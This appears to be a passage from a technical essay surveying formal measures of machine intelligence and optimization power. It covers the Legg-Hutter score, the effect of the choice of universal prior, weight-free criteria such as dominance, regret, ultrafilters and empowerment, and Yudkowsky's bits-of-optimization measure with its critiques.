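One could reply that nobody would choose a machine designed to punish AIXI for pressing left. Leike and Hutter agree that their machines should count as unnatural, but a rule that excludes them is hard to find. One candidate rule is that a machine and some ordinary machine U must each be able to imitate the other with a short extra program, called an interpreter. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) notes that the constant in the invariance theorem is as large as such an interpreter, so limiting the interpreter's length would also limit how much complexities can change between the two machines.

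Leike and Hutter calculated upper limits on these lengths for their first two machines, and the thesis added a third. In the table, c is a constant that may differ from row to row, and K(U) is the length of the shortest program that makes U imitate itself.

| Prior | Bits needed to run the bad machine on U | Bits needed to run U on the bad machine |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference prior | K(U) + K(m) + c | m |
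| Dogmatic prior | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + c | −log₂ ε, rounded up |
| Gödel prior | K(U) + K(arithmetic) + c | 0 |

A limit on length would exclude the indifference prior for a long-lived agent, because if a million steps matter, the table's figure for running U on the bad machine is a million bits. It would not exclude the dogmatic prior, because running U on the dogmatic machine takes only 7 extra bits with ε = 0.01 and 10 with ε = 0.001. Each further bit halves the expected reward at which AIXI would abandon its dogma. In the two-button case, multiplying the original weights by 0.01 also takes about 7 bits.

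In the other direction, the length depends on the length of the policy's description. A limit could exclude a dogma with a long description, such as a particular way of playing chess. But "do nothing" and "always press left" have very short descriptions, so most of the length comes from K(U) and the constant, which any comparison with U has to allow for. A limit strict enough to exclude these dogmas would probably also exclude many unobjectionable machines.

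The Gödel prior affects AIXItl, a computable relative of AIXI that acts only on policies whose estimates of their own reward it has proved not to be too high. The machine behind this prior first spends a few steps searching for a contradiction in ordinary arithmetic, and it would give a nonsensical output if it found one. Assuming that arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds and the machine behaves exactly like U on every program, so the prior leaves all Legg-Hutter scores unchanged. But arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, as Kurt Gödel showed, so AIXItl can never complete the proofs it needs and never approves any policy. This failure is evidence that AIXItl is fragile, but it isn't evidence about the score.

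Leike and Hutter's more basic objection is that the rule measures distance from U, so someone has to choose U first. Unless some principle singles out a natural machine to use as U, that choice is arbitrary too.

The reply about contrived machines still has some force, because each theorem shows only that a bad universal prior exists. None of them shows that two machines proposed for other reasons would rank real AI systems differently. But the theorems do refute the idea that any universal prior will do, and with it Legg and Hutter's hope that basing the weights on computation was enough to make the measure objective. A defender of the score must also argue for a particular machine, or for a narrower class of machines that agree on the rankings people care about. Dropping the weights entirely is not an easy alternative, since Leike and Hutter also prove that no agent then beats any other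 across all computable environments.

### Does general intelligence need a task distribution?

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, applies the argument to the label "artificial general intelligence." He defines AGI by nine conditions, among them breadth, transfer of learning between tasks, robustness, and well-calibrated confidence. The definition assumes a family of tasks, a task distribution, a performance measure and a resource budget. Breadth, for example, could mean scoring at least 0.7 on at least 95% of the tasks in the distribution. Majumdar concludes that a claim of AGI that doesn't specify the distribution is undefined, and that forecasts of when AGI will arrive are "category errors."

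Most of this follows almost directly from the definitions. To prove that AGI is relative, Majumdar puts all the weight first on a task the agent does well and then on one it does badly, so the agent passes under the first weighting and fails under the second. The proof is incomplete because it covers only levels of performance, and an agent must also meet other conditions to pass, such as improving through experience with earlier tasks. A suitable example could probably complete the proof.

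Another theorem is that an agent's lowest possible average, over all distributions on a finite set of tasks, equals its result on its worst task. This is true because a critic can put all the weight on that task. Majumdar infers that no distribution-independent standard of AGI can rest on average performance alone. But the theorem also implies that an agent meets such a standard if its worst result is above the required average. For example, an agent with results of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.75 on three tasks averages more than 0.7 under every weighting. Perhaps no agent could do this on a very broad family of tasks, but the theorem does not prove that.

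Leike and Hutter's results are more informative than Majumdar's because they show that the verdict can change even when only universal priors, which were meant to exclude arbitrary weights, are allowed. Majumdar allows any distribution, so it is no surprise that the verdict can change.

#### Small shifts in the distribution

Majumdar also argues that arbitrarily small changes in the task distribution can destroy an agent's AGI status. In his proof, he moves a share η of the weight to a task that the agent fails. The agent then fails at least that share of the time, so it loses breadth once η exceeds the share of failures that the standard allows. The change therefore has to be larger than the allowed share, so it is not arbitrarily small.

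Suppose the standard tolerates 5% failures and the agent fails 2% of the time. Moving one percentage point of weight can raise its failures to 3% at most, so it still passes. Making it fail the standard would take a move of more than three points. Arbitrarily small changes can make a passing agent fail the standard only if the agent is exactly at the limit or the standard tolerates no failures. Majumdar's theorem on robustness has a similar gap, since its proof works only when the tolerance is zero.

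With this correction, the argument is useful to anyone who sets a standard. An agent's margin above the standard is also the largest shift in weight after which it is certain to still meet the standard. The margin does not measure how far real use will differ from the test, and three points may be very little if users bring many tasks that the test left out.

#### What testing can establish

Majumdar takes one substantial result from learning theory. Suppose an agent trains on n tasks drawn at random from a distribution. On average, the gap between its performance on those tasks and on new ones from the same distribution is at most

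√(2I / n),

where I measures how much the trained agent depends on which tasks it happened to see. If I is 8 and n is 1,600, the gap is at most 0.1. An agent that memorizes its training tasks has a large I, so its training results may say little about new tasks. Majumdar draws the opposite lesson and writes that training results are unreliable evidence when I is *small*. By his own formula, a small I makes the gap small and the evidence better. The bound does add something to the definitions, but it covers only new tasks from the same distribution, so it can't help someone decide which distribution to use.

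He then argues that no finite number of test results can settle whether an agent qualifies under every possible distribution. His proof compares a distribution under which the agent passes with another that adds a single failed task, whose weight exceeds the tolerated share of failures. The inequality he states does not follow. If the standard tolerates 5% failures and the added task has a weight of 6%, the chance that 200 random tasks all miss it is about four in a million, so a tester could easily tell the two distributions apart. His argument supports only the familiar point that if an agent's true failure rate is extremely close to the limit, no fixed number of tests can reliably show which side it is on.

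Majumdar's last major result is that no program can read the code of an arbitrary agent and always decide correctly whether it is an AGI. He relies on Rice's theorem, under which no program can decide any non-trivial property of what other programs do. For any program P, one can write an agent that first runs P and then, if P finishes, behaves like an AGI. Deciding whether this agent is an AGI would require deciding whether P ever finishes, and no general method can do that. Majumdar infers that an AI system cannot certify itself as an AGI, and that plans for repeated self-improvement fail if they depend on such certificates.

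Rice's theorem covers programs that may run for any length of time, but Majumdar's agents have a limited budget. If P has to finish within a million steps, one can run it for a million steps to see whether it does. If the set of tasks is finite and running time is limited, a program could in principle check every agent by running it on every task, although this might take far too long to be practical. With infinitely many tasks, such a check may again be impossible, but the proof would have to show this for agents with limited budgets.

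Even where the theorem applies, it rules out only a program that gives the right answer for every possible agent. Once someone has chosen a distribution of tasks, a tester or the AI system itself can still run a particular agent on a random sample and estimate its success rate within a known margin of error.

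## Comparisons that use no weights

Averaging an agent's results across environments requires weights, but some other ways of comparing agents do not. One can require one agent to outperform another in every environment, compare only their worst results or their long-run behaviour, rank them in each environment and combine the rankings with a voting rule, or count the outcomes each agent could bring about.

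### Dominance

An agent meets the literal prior-free standard if it never does worse than its rival and sometimes does better. It is then said to dominate the rival, and it scores at least as high under any choice of weights. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy dominates it. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy is, so Pareto optimality does not distinguish AIXI from any other policy.

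No policy σ dominates another policy π. For σ to do better than π in any environment, the two must act differently somewhere, so there is a history h, possible under both, after which they first choose different actions. Let a be the action that π chooses. Leike and Hutter construct a "buddy environment" for π, which produces the observations and rewards in h, then gives the maximum reward forever if the agent takes action a and no further reward if it takes any other action. Both policies collect the same rewards during h, but only π receives any reward afterwards, so σ does not dominate π.

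The buddy environment must be computable, and it is even if π is not, because its program needs to store only the finite history h and the action a. The environment also has finitely many states, so the result holds for much smaller classes than the class of all computable environments. A similar construction covers agents that randomize, by rewarding an action that π takes with higher probability than σ does.

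For example, a strong chess program might open with a central pawn, while another program always plays the first legal move in alphabetical order and so opens with an edge pawn. The second program's buddy environment displays an ordinary chessboard and gives endless reward for moving the edge pawn. Most people would want to exclude this environment, but they would then have to say which others to exclude.

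### Worst cases and regret

Decision theorists have long used criteria that need no probabilities. Dominitz and Manski describe two of them as alternatives to the Bayesian approach, which includes the Legg-Hutter score. The maximin criterion, studied by the statistician Abraham Wald, ranks options by their worst result. Leonard Savage found this too pessimistic and proposed ranking options by their largest regret, the gap between the best possible result and the result obtained.

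The maximin criterion ranks all agents equally when it is applied over all computable environments. One environment gives a reward of 0 whatever the agent does, so every agent's worst result is 0. Removing that environment barely helps, because others give a reward only if the agent's first n presses match a secret code. With two buttons there are 2ⁿ possible codes, so for any agent there is a code it enters with probability at most 1/2ⁿ. Longer codes therefore bring any agent's worst result arbitrarily close to 0.

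Regret deals better with the hopeless environment, since nobody could have earned anything there and every agent's regret is 0. The codes are still a problem, even when they are only one press long. Let |A| be the number of available actions. The probabilities of an agent's possible first actions sum to 1, so at least one action has a probability of at most 1/|A|. In an environment that pays 1 for starting with that action and 0 otherwise, the best possible result is 1 and the agent expects at most 1/|A|. Hence

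largest regret ≥ 1 − 1/|A|.

When each environment rewards a different first action, every agent's largest regret is at least 0.5 with two actions and 0.9 with ten. If these were the only environments, an agent that picked its first action at random would beat one that always started the same way, whose largest regret is 1. This difference becomes negligible when the agent must enter a long code to earn the reward. With two buttons and a code of ten presses, every agent has a regret above 0.999 for some code, and the bound approaches 1 as the code grows.

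A longer lifetime doesn't make the problem easier. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* pairs the earlier two-button environment with a copy that swaps the buttons, and a correct first press earns a reward of 1 per step. An agent that always makes the same first press has a regret of m after m steps in one of the two environments, and choosing by coin toss only reduces this to m/2. Theorists call a class of environments learnable if some agent's regret is guaranteed to grow more slowly than time. The class of all computable environments is not learnable.

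### Long-run performance

Since no agent can avoid every early mistake, one could ask only whether it eventually learns to act well. Weak asymptotic optimality is a precise version of this demand. At each step k, let V* be the most reward that any policy could expect from that point on, and let V be what the agent can expect. The average gap must vanish in every environment:

(1/t) · Σ (V*ₖ − Vₖ) → 0 as t grows, summing over steps k = 1 to t.

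The definition contains no weights, so the choice of reference machine cannot affect it. Leike and Hutter compare six notions of optimality and conclude that only this one is both achievable and nontrivial.

It does separate some agents. AIXI fails under every universal prior, while BayesExp, a version of AIXI with extra exploration, passes if its planning horizon grows slowly enough. Laurent Orseau, who proved AIXI's failure, called the cause the "good enough effect". Suppose one button gives a reward of 1/2 at every step and another starts a long stretch without any reward. AIXI will try the second button for a while and then stop for good, say after step 1,000. In another environment, everything is identical up to step 1,000, but from then on the second button leads to a reward of 1 at every step. AIXI no longer presses that button, so it keeps losing half of the available reward. A different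 prior may change when AIXI stops, but one can then change the environment to match.

The criterion gives only a pass or a fail, and behaviour over any finite period doesn't affect the result. An agent that does nothing for a billion steps and then starts to follow BayesExp also passes. A trapped agent again counts as having no shortfall, so it can pass when an agent that earns more reward fails. Suppose that going left leads to a pit with no reward ever, and going right leads to a room with two levers, which give rewards of 0.9 and 1. An agent in the pit passes in this environment, while one that pulls the 0.9 lever forever fails. Leike and Hutter also object that BayesExp must take exploratory actions even when it expects them to lose a great deal of reward or be extremely dangerous.

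A more basic difficulty is that the criterion cannot distinguish between any two AI systems that people could build, because every program fails the test. Putnam's argument about predictors also applies to agents. For any program, there is an environment that at each step rewards only the button the program is less likely to press.

### Letting environments vote

In *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, Samuel Alexander treats a comparison of two agents as an election with environments as the voters. Each environment votes for the agent that earns more reward there, or for a tie. The size of the lead does not matter, because multiplying all of an environment's rewards by 10,000 would enlarge the lead without changing anything else about the environment.

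The hard part is defining a majority. Simple majorities can form a cycle even with three environments. If three agents rank A, B, C in the first environment, B, C, A in the second, and C, A, B in the third, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. With infinitely many environments, two agents may also each win infinitely many votes.

Alexander solves both problems with an ultrafilter, which is a list of the sets of environments that count as winning. It has to follow four rules:

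- The empty set does not win.
- Any set that contains a winning set also wins.
- The overlap of two winning sets wins.
- For any set of environments, either that set or the set of all the others wins.

The last rule guarantees a result for every pair of agents. The overlap rule prevents cycles. If A beats B throughout one winning set and B beats C throughout another, then A beats C in every environment that belongs to both. The overlap is also a winning set, so A beats C overall.

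The simplest ultrafilter consists of all sets that contain one particular environment. That environment is then a dictator, and the other votes don't matter. Alexander rejects this option because, in any single environment, an agent that ignores its observations and follows a fixed list of actions can match any agent that does not randomize. If there are finitely many environments, every ultrafilter has a dictator. With infinitely many, there are also *free* ultrafilters, which have none. Mathematicians have proved that free ultrafilters exist and that nobody can give a concrete example of one.

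A free ultrafilter ranks every pair of agents consistently without numerical weights on single environments, but the results of any finite number of tests have no effect on the ranking, because no finite set of environments is a winning set. It also ranks teams of agents oddly. Suppose A does well in environments whose first observation is an even number, and B does well in all the others. An agent that checks the first observation and then acts as A or B would do well everywhere. Alexander proves that it only ties with A or with B, because one of the two groups of environments is a winning set and the other has no influence.

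Which group wins depends on the ultrafilter. If both groups are infinite, some free ultrafilters make the "even" environments win and others make the "odd" ones win, and these rank A and B in opposite orders. An ultrafilter is an extreme kind of prior, because if each winning set has weight 1 and each losing set has weight 0, the weights of sets that do not overlap add up as probabilities should. Alexander calls the ultrafilter a "master-parameter" that hides many complicated choices, and he thinks different ones might capture different types of intelligence. That is a reasonable view of intelligence, but accepting it means giving up on a single ranking that needs no such choice.

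### Counting what an agent could bring about

Another approach counts an agent's options instead of measuring how well it does, so nobody has to say which outcomes are desirable. *Empowerment*, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, is the largest number of bits that an agent could send into the future state of its surroundings through its choice of actions. An agent that can reliably produce any of eight distinguishable states has an empowerment of 3 bits, because 2³ = 8. If its actions have unpredictable results, its empowerment is lower.

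Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, develop a related measure. They want AI systems to preserve and increase human power, so they measure the power of people, but the formula could apply to any agent:

W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ, summed over all possible goals g.

V(g) is the probability that an agent with goal g achieves it, and ζ is a number the designer chooses. An agent that can achieve any one of k goals with certainty, and none of the others, has log₂ k bits of power.

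The result depends on how someone divides the possible futures into goals. Suppose robot A can go to any of eight rooms. Robot B can go to only four rooms, but it can paint the room it chooses any of four colours.

| What counts as a separate goal | Power of A | Power of B |
|---|---|---|
| Which room the robot is in | log₂ 8 = 3 bits | log₂ 4 = 2 bits |
| Which room it is in, and the room's colour | log₂ 8 = 3 bits | log₂ 16 = 4 bits |

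The ranking reverses because B's choice of colours counts only in the second row. Empowerment has the same weakness, since someone has to decide which states count as different. Counting also gives each goal in the list equal weight, so splitting one goal into four quadruples the weight of that part of the future. Heitzig and Potham are aware of the difficulty, and define goals as sets of states because single-state goals would behave badly whenever someone made the model of the world more detailed.

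The measured power also depends on the exponent ζ. An agent that can choose between two coin tosses, each with its own two outcomes, can give any one of four goals a probability of 1/2. With ζ = 1, the sum is 2, which is 1 bit of power. With ζ = 2, the value Heitzig and Potham prefer, the sum is 1, which is 0 bits. They want ζ above 1 so that an AI system has a reason to reduce the uncertainty people face.

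#### Why orderings of power are incomplete

One can also compare options directly, without counting them. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes an agent's options as lotteries, or probability distributions over final outcomes. One situation gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more. By this dominance test, surviving leaves an agent with every option it would have if destroyed, provided that it could get the result of its destruction by doing nothing. Free information never removes an option either, because the agent can ignore it.

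Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so this ordering leaves many pairs unranked. Tarsney proves that no complete ordering can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose if it has to work for every distribution of goals that meets three conditions. The distribution must treat all outcomes alike, rule out no set of preferences of positive size, and give zero probability to complete indifference.

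His proof compares two situations, each with ten possible outcomes. In the first, the agent can rule out one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/4, leaving each of the others at 1/12. The agent may be "easy to please", valuing one outcome at 0 and the other nine at 1, or "hard to please", valuing one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0.

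| | Strike out one outcome | Raise one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | 11/12 |
| Hard to please | 1/9 | 1/4 |

An easy-to-please agent wants the power to avoid the one bad outcome, while a hard-to-please agent wants the power to promote the one good outcome. The situation a random agent is more likely to choose therefore depends on how common each type is. Completing the ordering requires information about the distribution of goals, which is a prior.

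One can define a complete numerical measure of power without contradicting the theorem, for instance by averaging the highest probability that the agent can give to each possible event. But such a measure will sometimes fail to predict what agents want.

Tarsney notes that absolute power is an important exception. An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome with certainty, so it would have every lottery that any other situation offers. Absolute power therefore ranks at the top whatever the agent's goals are, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. This result helps much less with comparing ordinary levels of power, such as those of rival firms or states.

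### Restricting the environments

All these criteria become more informative when applied to fewer environments. In the earlier coin game, neither guesser dominates the other, but the worst-case criteria rank them. The table adds a third pair of coins, which land heads one time in ten.

| Chance of heads for each coin | "One" wins | "Two" wins | Best guess wins | Regret of "one" | Regret of "two" |
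|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% | 0 points | 25 points |
| 90% | 18% | 81% | 81% | 63 points | 0 points |
| 10% | 18% | 1% | 81% | 63 points | 80 points |

If only the first two pairs count, "two" has the better worst result (25% against 18%) and the smaller maximum regret (25 points against 63). If the third pair is included, "one" does better on both criteria. Neither criterion uses weights, but both depend on someone's decision about whether to include the third pair.

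Larger classes can also support useful comparisons. In a bandit problem, an agent chooses among K slot machines with unknown payouts. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) reports that the lowest possible worst-case regret over T plays is proportional to √(KT), and that Thompson sampling achieves this rate. With 10 machines and 100,000 plays, √(KT) is 1,000, while an agent that always plays the same machine can have a regret as high as 100,000. This large difference in skill holds without any assumption about which payouts are likely.

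The next step up is a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states it can observe. The lower bound on worst-case regret also grows with the number of states and actions and with the diameter, which is roughly the time the agent needs to travel between the two states hardest to connect. A trap makes the diameter infinite. For more general environments, Leike and colleagues assume recoverability, meaning that the lasting loss from earlier mistakes shrinks toward zero if the agent later switches to the best policy. Under this assumption and some mild conditions on how the agent discounts later rewards, Thompson sampling's regret grows more slowly than time. They call the assumption unavoidable, but it excludes irreversible mistakes, which are among the most important for safety.

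Restricting the environments is also a choice, though a coarser one than assigning a weight to each. Dominitz and Manski point out that the selected action can change greatly with the set of possible states, and that decision theory has no rule for choosing this set. If the set is too small, some actions wrongly appear dominated, and if it is too large, some dominated actions appear undominated. They would base the set on evidence and credible assumptions, but admit that "credible" is vague.

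Dominance is less sensitive to the choice of environments than the worst-case criteria are. Adding an environment can leave two agents unranked, but it can't put the dominated agent ahead. If a new model beats an old one on all nine tests in an index, no reweighting of those tests can reverse the order. If the old model did better on an added tenth test, the two would be unranked.

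## Optimization power in bits, relative to a goal and a baseline

Dominance can show that one model is ahead of another, but not by how much. In *Optimization*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) proposed a measure that can quantify the difference. It evaluates one result at a time, so it needs no weights over tasks, but someone has to supply a goal and a baseline distribution.

First, rank the possible outcomes by the system's goal. Then add up the baseline probabilities of every outcome at least as good as the one the system reached, and take the negative logarithm of the sum:

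OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x).

Suppose a parcel can arrive on any of eight days, and a courier delivers it on the second day. The table shows how the score depends on the goal and the baseline.

| Goal | Baseline | Chance of doing at least this well | Optimization power |
|---|---|---|---|
| As early as possible | All eight days equally likely | 2/8 | 2 bits |
| As early as possible | First two days have a joint chance of 1/64 | 1/64 | 6 bits |
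| As late as possible | All eight days equally likely | 7/8 | 0.19 bits |

Each extra bit halves the baseline probability of hitting the target, so 20 bits corresponds to a chance of about one in a million. Bits from unrelated results add. The chance of hitting both a one-in-four target and an unrelated one-in-eight target is one in 32, which is 2 + 3 = 5 bits.

Yudkowsky's first version allowed counting the possible outcomes. One of his examples is a Toyota Corolla, since almost none of the possible arrangements of its atoms would make a working vehicle. But the count depends on what someone lists as possible. A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined a list that includes a vast number of ways for the laws of physics to break, all worse than the laws continuing to hold. On that list, a system that does nothing gets an enormous score whenever the laws hold. A baseline distribution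 avoids this by giving outcomes where the laws break almost no probability.

### What the baseline is for

Defenders of the measure do not consider its dependence on a baseline a flaw. According to *Measuring Optimization Power*, the number of bits measures how surprising a result would be without an optimizer. Suppose a robot tidies a messy room. If the room had a 1/2,048 chance of ending up tidy without the robot, the robot's optimization power is 11 bits.

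One critic objected that a person who understood the robot completely would not be surprised by the tidy room, so nothing would count as an optimizer to someone who knew everything. Alex Altair, who studies the theory of optimization, replied that the score measures how surprising the outcome would be if no optimizer were present. Learning how the robot works therefore doesn't change the score, though learning more about the room can raise it. For example, if the chance of a tidy room without the robot turns out to be 1/4,096, the score rises to 12 bits.

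Another reply was that a controlled experiment can replace the supposition. An experimenter sets up two identical messy rooms and puts the robot in only one, much as uplift studies compare what people achieve with and without an AI system. The experimenter can then observe the baseline, at least for a device that can be removed. But it would take many thousands of trials to distinguish a probability of 1/2,048 from 1/4,096, and nobody can rerun last year without a particular company or AI system in it.

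The number of bits does not by itself determine how strongly a result supports the presence of an optimizer. Yudkowsky wrote that the measure "plugs directly into Bayesian updating", so that highly optimized results are strong evidence for an optimizer. A commenter pointed out that the measure gives the probability of doing *at least* this well by chance, whereas Bayes' rule needs the probability of the actual result, both with and without an optimizer. If every optimizer that might be present would achieve at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimizer, even though the probability of doing at least that well by chance is only 1 in 1,024.

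#### Forgetting the agent

Constructing a baseline requires imagining the world without the agent. Yudkowsky describes riding to the airport in an unfamiliar city while a friend drives. He can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will arrive. If the route has ten junctions with three exits each, and only one sequence of turns gets there in time, a driver who turned at random would have a 1 in 59,049 chance of succeeding, so the friend exerts about 15.8 bits of optimization power relative to that baseline.

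Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, finds this baseline rather artificial. Yudkowsky believes his friend is competent, so he considers arriving on time very likely. To get a baseline of random turns, he has to forget his friend's competence while keeping everything he knows about the city. Demski suspects that any general procedure for this would have to locate the agent first, in which case the measure could be used to check agents already found but not to find them.

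The phrase "if the system did not act" can also describe more than one baseline. If the friend had not offered a lift, Yudkowsky would presumably have taken a taxi and caught his flight anyway, so the friend's optimization power on that baseline is close to zero. This measures how much difference the friend made, whereas a baseline of random turns measures how skillfully the friend drove. Both are sensible things to measure.

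The reader who said that finding the correct default is the whole problem therefore had a point. We can't know how likely a result would have been without the system unless we already know a lot about how hard that result is to get in that environment. An experiment can supply this knowledge for the robot, but when an agent's absence would change what everyone else does, the baseline is at least partly a modelling choice.

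### Legg's objection

Shane Legg, who had proposed the Legg-Hutter score a year earlier, objected in the comments on Yudkowsky's post that the size of a target is a poor measure of how hard it is to find. A tiny target in a huge space is easy to hit if the space slopes towards it, while a larger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to hit if nothing guides the search.

A smooth hill with 100 coordinates, each with 1,000 possible values, has 10³⁰⁰ points, so reaching its peak takes about 997 bits of optimization. If the height depends only on the distance from the peak, a very short program can get there by improving one coordinate at a time, with at most 100,000 checks. Opening a safe with a million combinations takes only about 20 bits, but a wrong guess gives no hint about the right one, so a thief needs about half a million tries on average. Phil Goetz, another commenter,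 noted that you can make such a hill as large as you like without making the problem harder.

Someone else suggested converting hard spaces into easy ones before comparing targets. Legg answered that this is always possible, since one can list all the points from best to worst and pick the first, but making that list requires solving the problem already.

Yudkowsky replied that a task's difficulty depends on who is judging it. To a much more intelligent programmer, writing a chess program as good as Deep Blue might be trivial, but the program would play just as well. He would compare Kasparov with Deep Blue, since both have to win each game, rather than with the programmers, who did their work once. He defined optimization power as the ability to shape the world, and intelligence as optimization power divided by the resources used, so a man who loses his limbs becomes less powerful but not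 less intelligent.

The post had offered bits as a way "to quantify the power of a mind". Legg objected that a very simple algorithm on modest hardware can get a massive score without being a powerful mind in any reasonable sense.

Legg is right about minds, since even a bottle cap can get a high score. If the goal is to keep the water in the bottle, the cap achieves many bits of optimization, because without it the water could end up almost anywhere. *Defining optimization*, a page by the research group Dovetail, uses the capped bottle as a difficult case because hardly anyone would call a cap an optimizer. Yudkowsky's distinction is still useful for assessing what a system does to the world, since a simple program that reliably causes a disaster is as harmful as a complex one that does the same.

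But his distinction only moves the problem of choosing weights. *Measuring Optimization Power* ends by defining intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", and combining a system's bits at chess with its bits at driving again requires weights. Adding the bits is also a choice of weights, and it favours whichever domain has the smaller targets.

### Any behaviour maximizes some goal

So far we have assumed that the goal is known. If it isn't, one can always name a goal that makes a system look powerful. The economist Robin Hanson said in the same comments that without a narrow enough prior over possible preferences, we might explain any behaviour as the optimization of something. He added that this does not seem to cause much trouble in practice.

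Yudkowsky's answer is that a claim about goals must save more bits than it takes to state. Someone who says that a mind wanted a random-looking sequence of 30 coin flips can credit the mind with 30 bits of optimization, but needs about 30 bits to describe the sequence, so the claim saves nothing. Now suppose that it takes 15 bits to say that a chess program wants to win and is good at it, and that the program then wins 40 games that would otherwise have been even bets. The 15-bit description saves 40 bits, a net saving of 25. There must also be no shorter explanation that leaves out goals. If a coin always comes up heads, saying so predicts the flips as well as saying that the coin wants to land heads, and takes fewer bits.

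Yudkowsky's answer to Hanson accepts Hanson's premise. He wrote that most optimizers keep their preferences for longer than we watch them, and that suspecting such stability is "enough of a prior to deal with aliens". That may well be enough to recognize that a system has a goal, but comparing two systems also requires knowing the exact goal, because a slightly narrower one gives more bits for the same result.

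In *draft detecting optimization*, Altair makes a similar argument using Bayes' rule. Suppose the probability is 0.999 that a coin is fair and 0.0001 that it always lands heads. A fair coin produces 20 heads in a row about once in a million tries, so after 20 heads the second hypothesis is about 105 times as probable as the first. A mixed sequence of 20 flips has no such effect. A coin could always produce exactly that sequence, but there is an equally plausible hypothesis for each of the other million or so sequences. If all these hypotheses share the 0.0001 equally, the fair coin remains about 10,000 times as probable as the coin that always produces the observed sequence.

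Altair would set such priors by program length, so that an end state with a short description is a sign of optimization. Dingle and Hutter (2026) offer some support in *Simplicity and Complexity in Combinatorial Optimization*, arguing that under certain circumstances the best and worst solutions to a problem are more likely to be simple. But simple end states, such as a ball at rest at the bottom of a bowl, also occur without anything we would normally call an optimizer. *Defining optimization* counts such systems as optimizers, though boring ones, and describes the more interesting class as agents.

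Altair adds that program length is settled only "modulo choice of universal Turing machine". The choice of reference machine therefore matters again, this time because it affects the weights over goals. The effect may be small when a goal is much simpler than any alternative, but two candidate goals of similar length could switch order on another machine.

### Adding utilities

A ranking of outcomes also does not show how much better one outcome is than another. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* argues that this matters once results are uncertain. The obvious extension of Yudkowsky's measure is to average the bits over the possible results. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely at baseline and have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. One system always gets the middle outcome, for 0.58 bits. Another gets the best outcome half the time and the worst the other half, for an average of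 0.79 bits. The second system scores higher, although its expected utility is 2 and the first system's is 3.

Doing nothing also gets a positive score on average. If the baseline is a fair coin and heads is the better result, leaving the coin alone scores 1 bit half the time and 0 bits otherwise, an average of half a bit. With a very large number of equally likely outcomes, the average approaches 1.44 bits.

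*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to repair the measure by using the share of baseline expected utility, rather than of probability, that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. It measures utility from the worst outcome, so the score depends on outcomes that never happen. Take three equally likely outcomes with utilities of 0, 9 and 10. The best one scores 0.93 bits. Adding an outcome with a utility of −1,000 and a probability of zero raises that score to 1.58 bits. The post says this effect pushes scores arbitrarily low, but by its own formula they move towards Yudkowsky's original values as the worst utility falls, gradually losing the information about utilities.

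#### Utility as description length

John Wentworth took a different route from utilities to bits in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*. Efficient codes give short descriptions to probable things, as Morse code does with the letter "e". For any utility function u over finitely many states, one can imagine a model of the world in which better states are more probable:

P(x) = 2^(α·u(x)) / Z,

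where α is any positive number and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the best code for this model, describing state x takes log₂ Z − α·u(x) bits. Every gain in utility shortens the description by a proportional amount, so maximizing expected utility is the same as minimizing the expected length of the description. Building a house, for example, brings the world closer to a model in which there is probably a house.

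The equivalence is exact, but it does not provide a unit. With α = 1 and utilities of 0, 1 and 2, the three states take 2.81, 1.81 and 0.81 bits to describe, so moving from the worst to the best saves 2 bits. If all the utilities are doubled, the same move saves 4 bits, even though every choice between gambles stays the same, because those choices depend only on the ratios between differences in utility. Wentworth notes that there is a family of models, one for each α. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* concludes that the extra bits are extra units of utility, so rescaling the utility function also rescales the optimization power.

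One reader suggested that the scale might reflect a real property of the system. Actual systems seem to prefer better options only with some probability, and the scale could describe how large a difference between options has to be before it affects the system's choice. Nobody in the discussion could say how to find this number.

#### Six requirements and what they allow

A sequel to *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, from August 2023, asked which measures would avoid all these defects. Let p be the baseline distribution, q the distribution of outcomes once the system has acted, and u the utility function. The sequel states six formal requirements for a measure OP(p, q, u):

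1. It is continuous, so tiny changes in p, q or u do not make it jump.
2. Multiplying u by a positive number does not change it.
3. Adding a constant to u does not change it.
4. It is zero if expected utility is the same under q as under p.
5. It is higher whenever expected utility under q is higher.
6. If an action leads to q₁ with probability λ and to q₂ otherwise, its score is the same mixture of the scores for q₁ and q₂.

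Yudkowsky's measure, averaged over results, meets the second, third and sixth requirements and fails the others. The sequel proves that a measure meets all six only if it has a form that one can write as

OP(p, q, u) = (expected utility under q − expected utility under p) / s(p, u).

Here s is a positive unit that may depend on the baseline and the goal, but not on what the system did. For a fixed goal and baseline, every such measure therefore ranks systems by their expected utility, which we could do without a theory of optimization power.

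The theorem does not determine the unit. One could use the gap between the best and worst outcomes or, as a reader of the first post suggested, the standard deviation of utility under the baseline. The choice affects comparisons between systems with different goals or baselines, which are the comparisons people wanted a common scale for. The sequel takes the theorem as moderately strong evidence that no interesting measure meets all six requirements, but allows that some subtler choice of s might work. It also does not settle how to combine scores over a sequence of actions.

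One can also reject a requirement, such as the fifth. A commenter compared taking a menial job with robbing someone at gunpoint and getting away with it, and supposed that the job pays more. Under the fifth requirement, the robbery has less optimization power, even though it may be much harder to pull off. This is a defect only if the measure should reflect difficulty as well as useful results.

#### Garrabrant's measure

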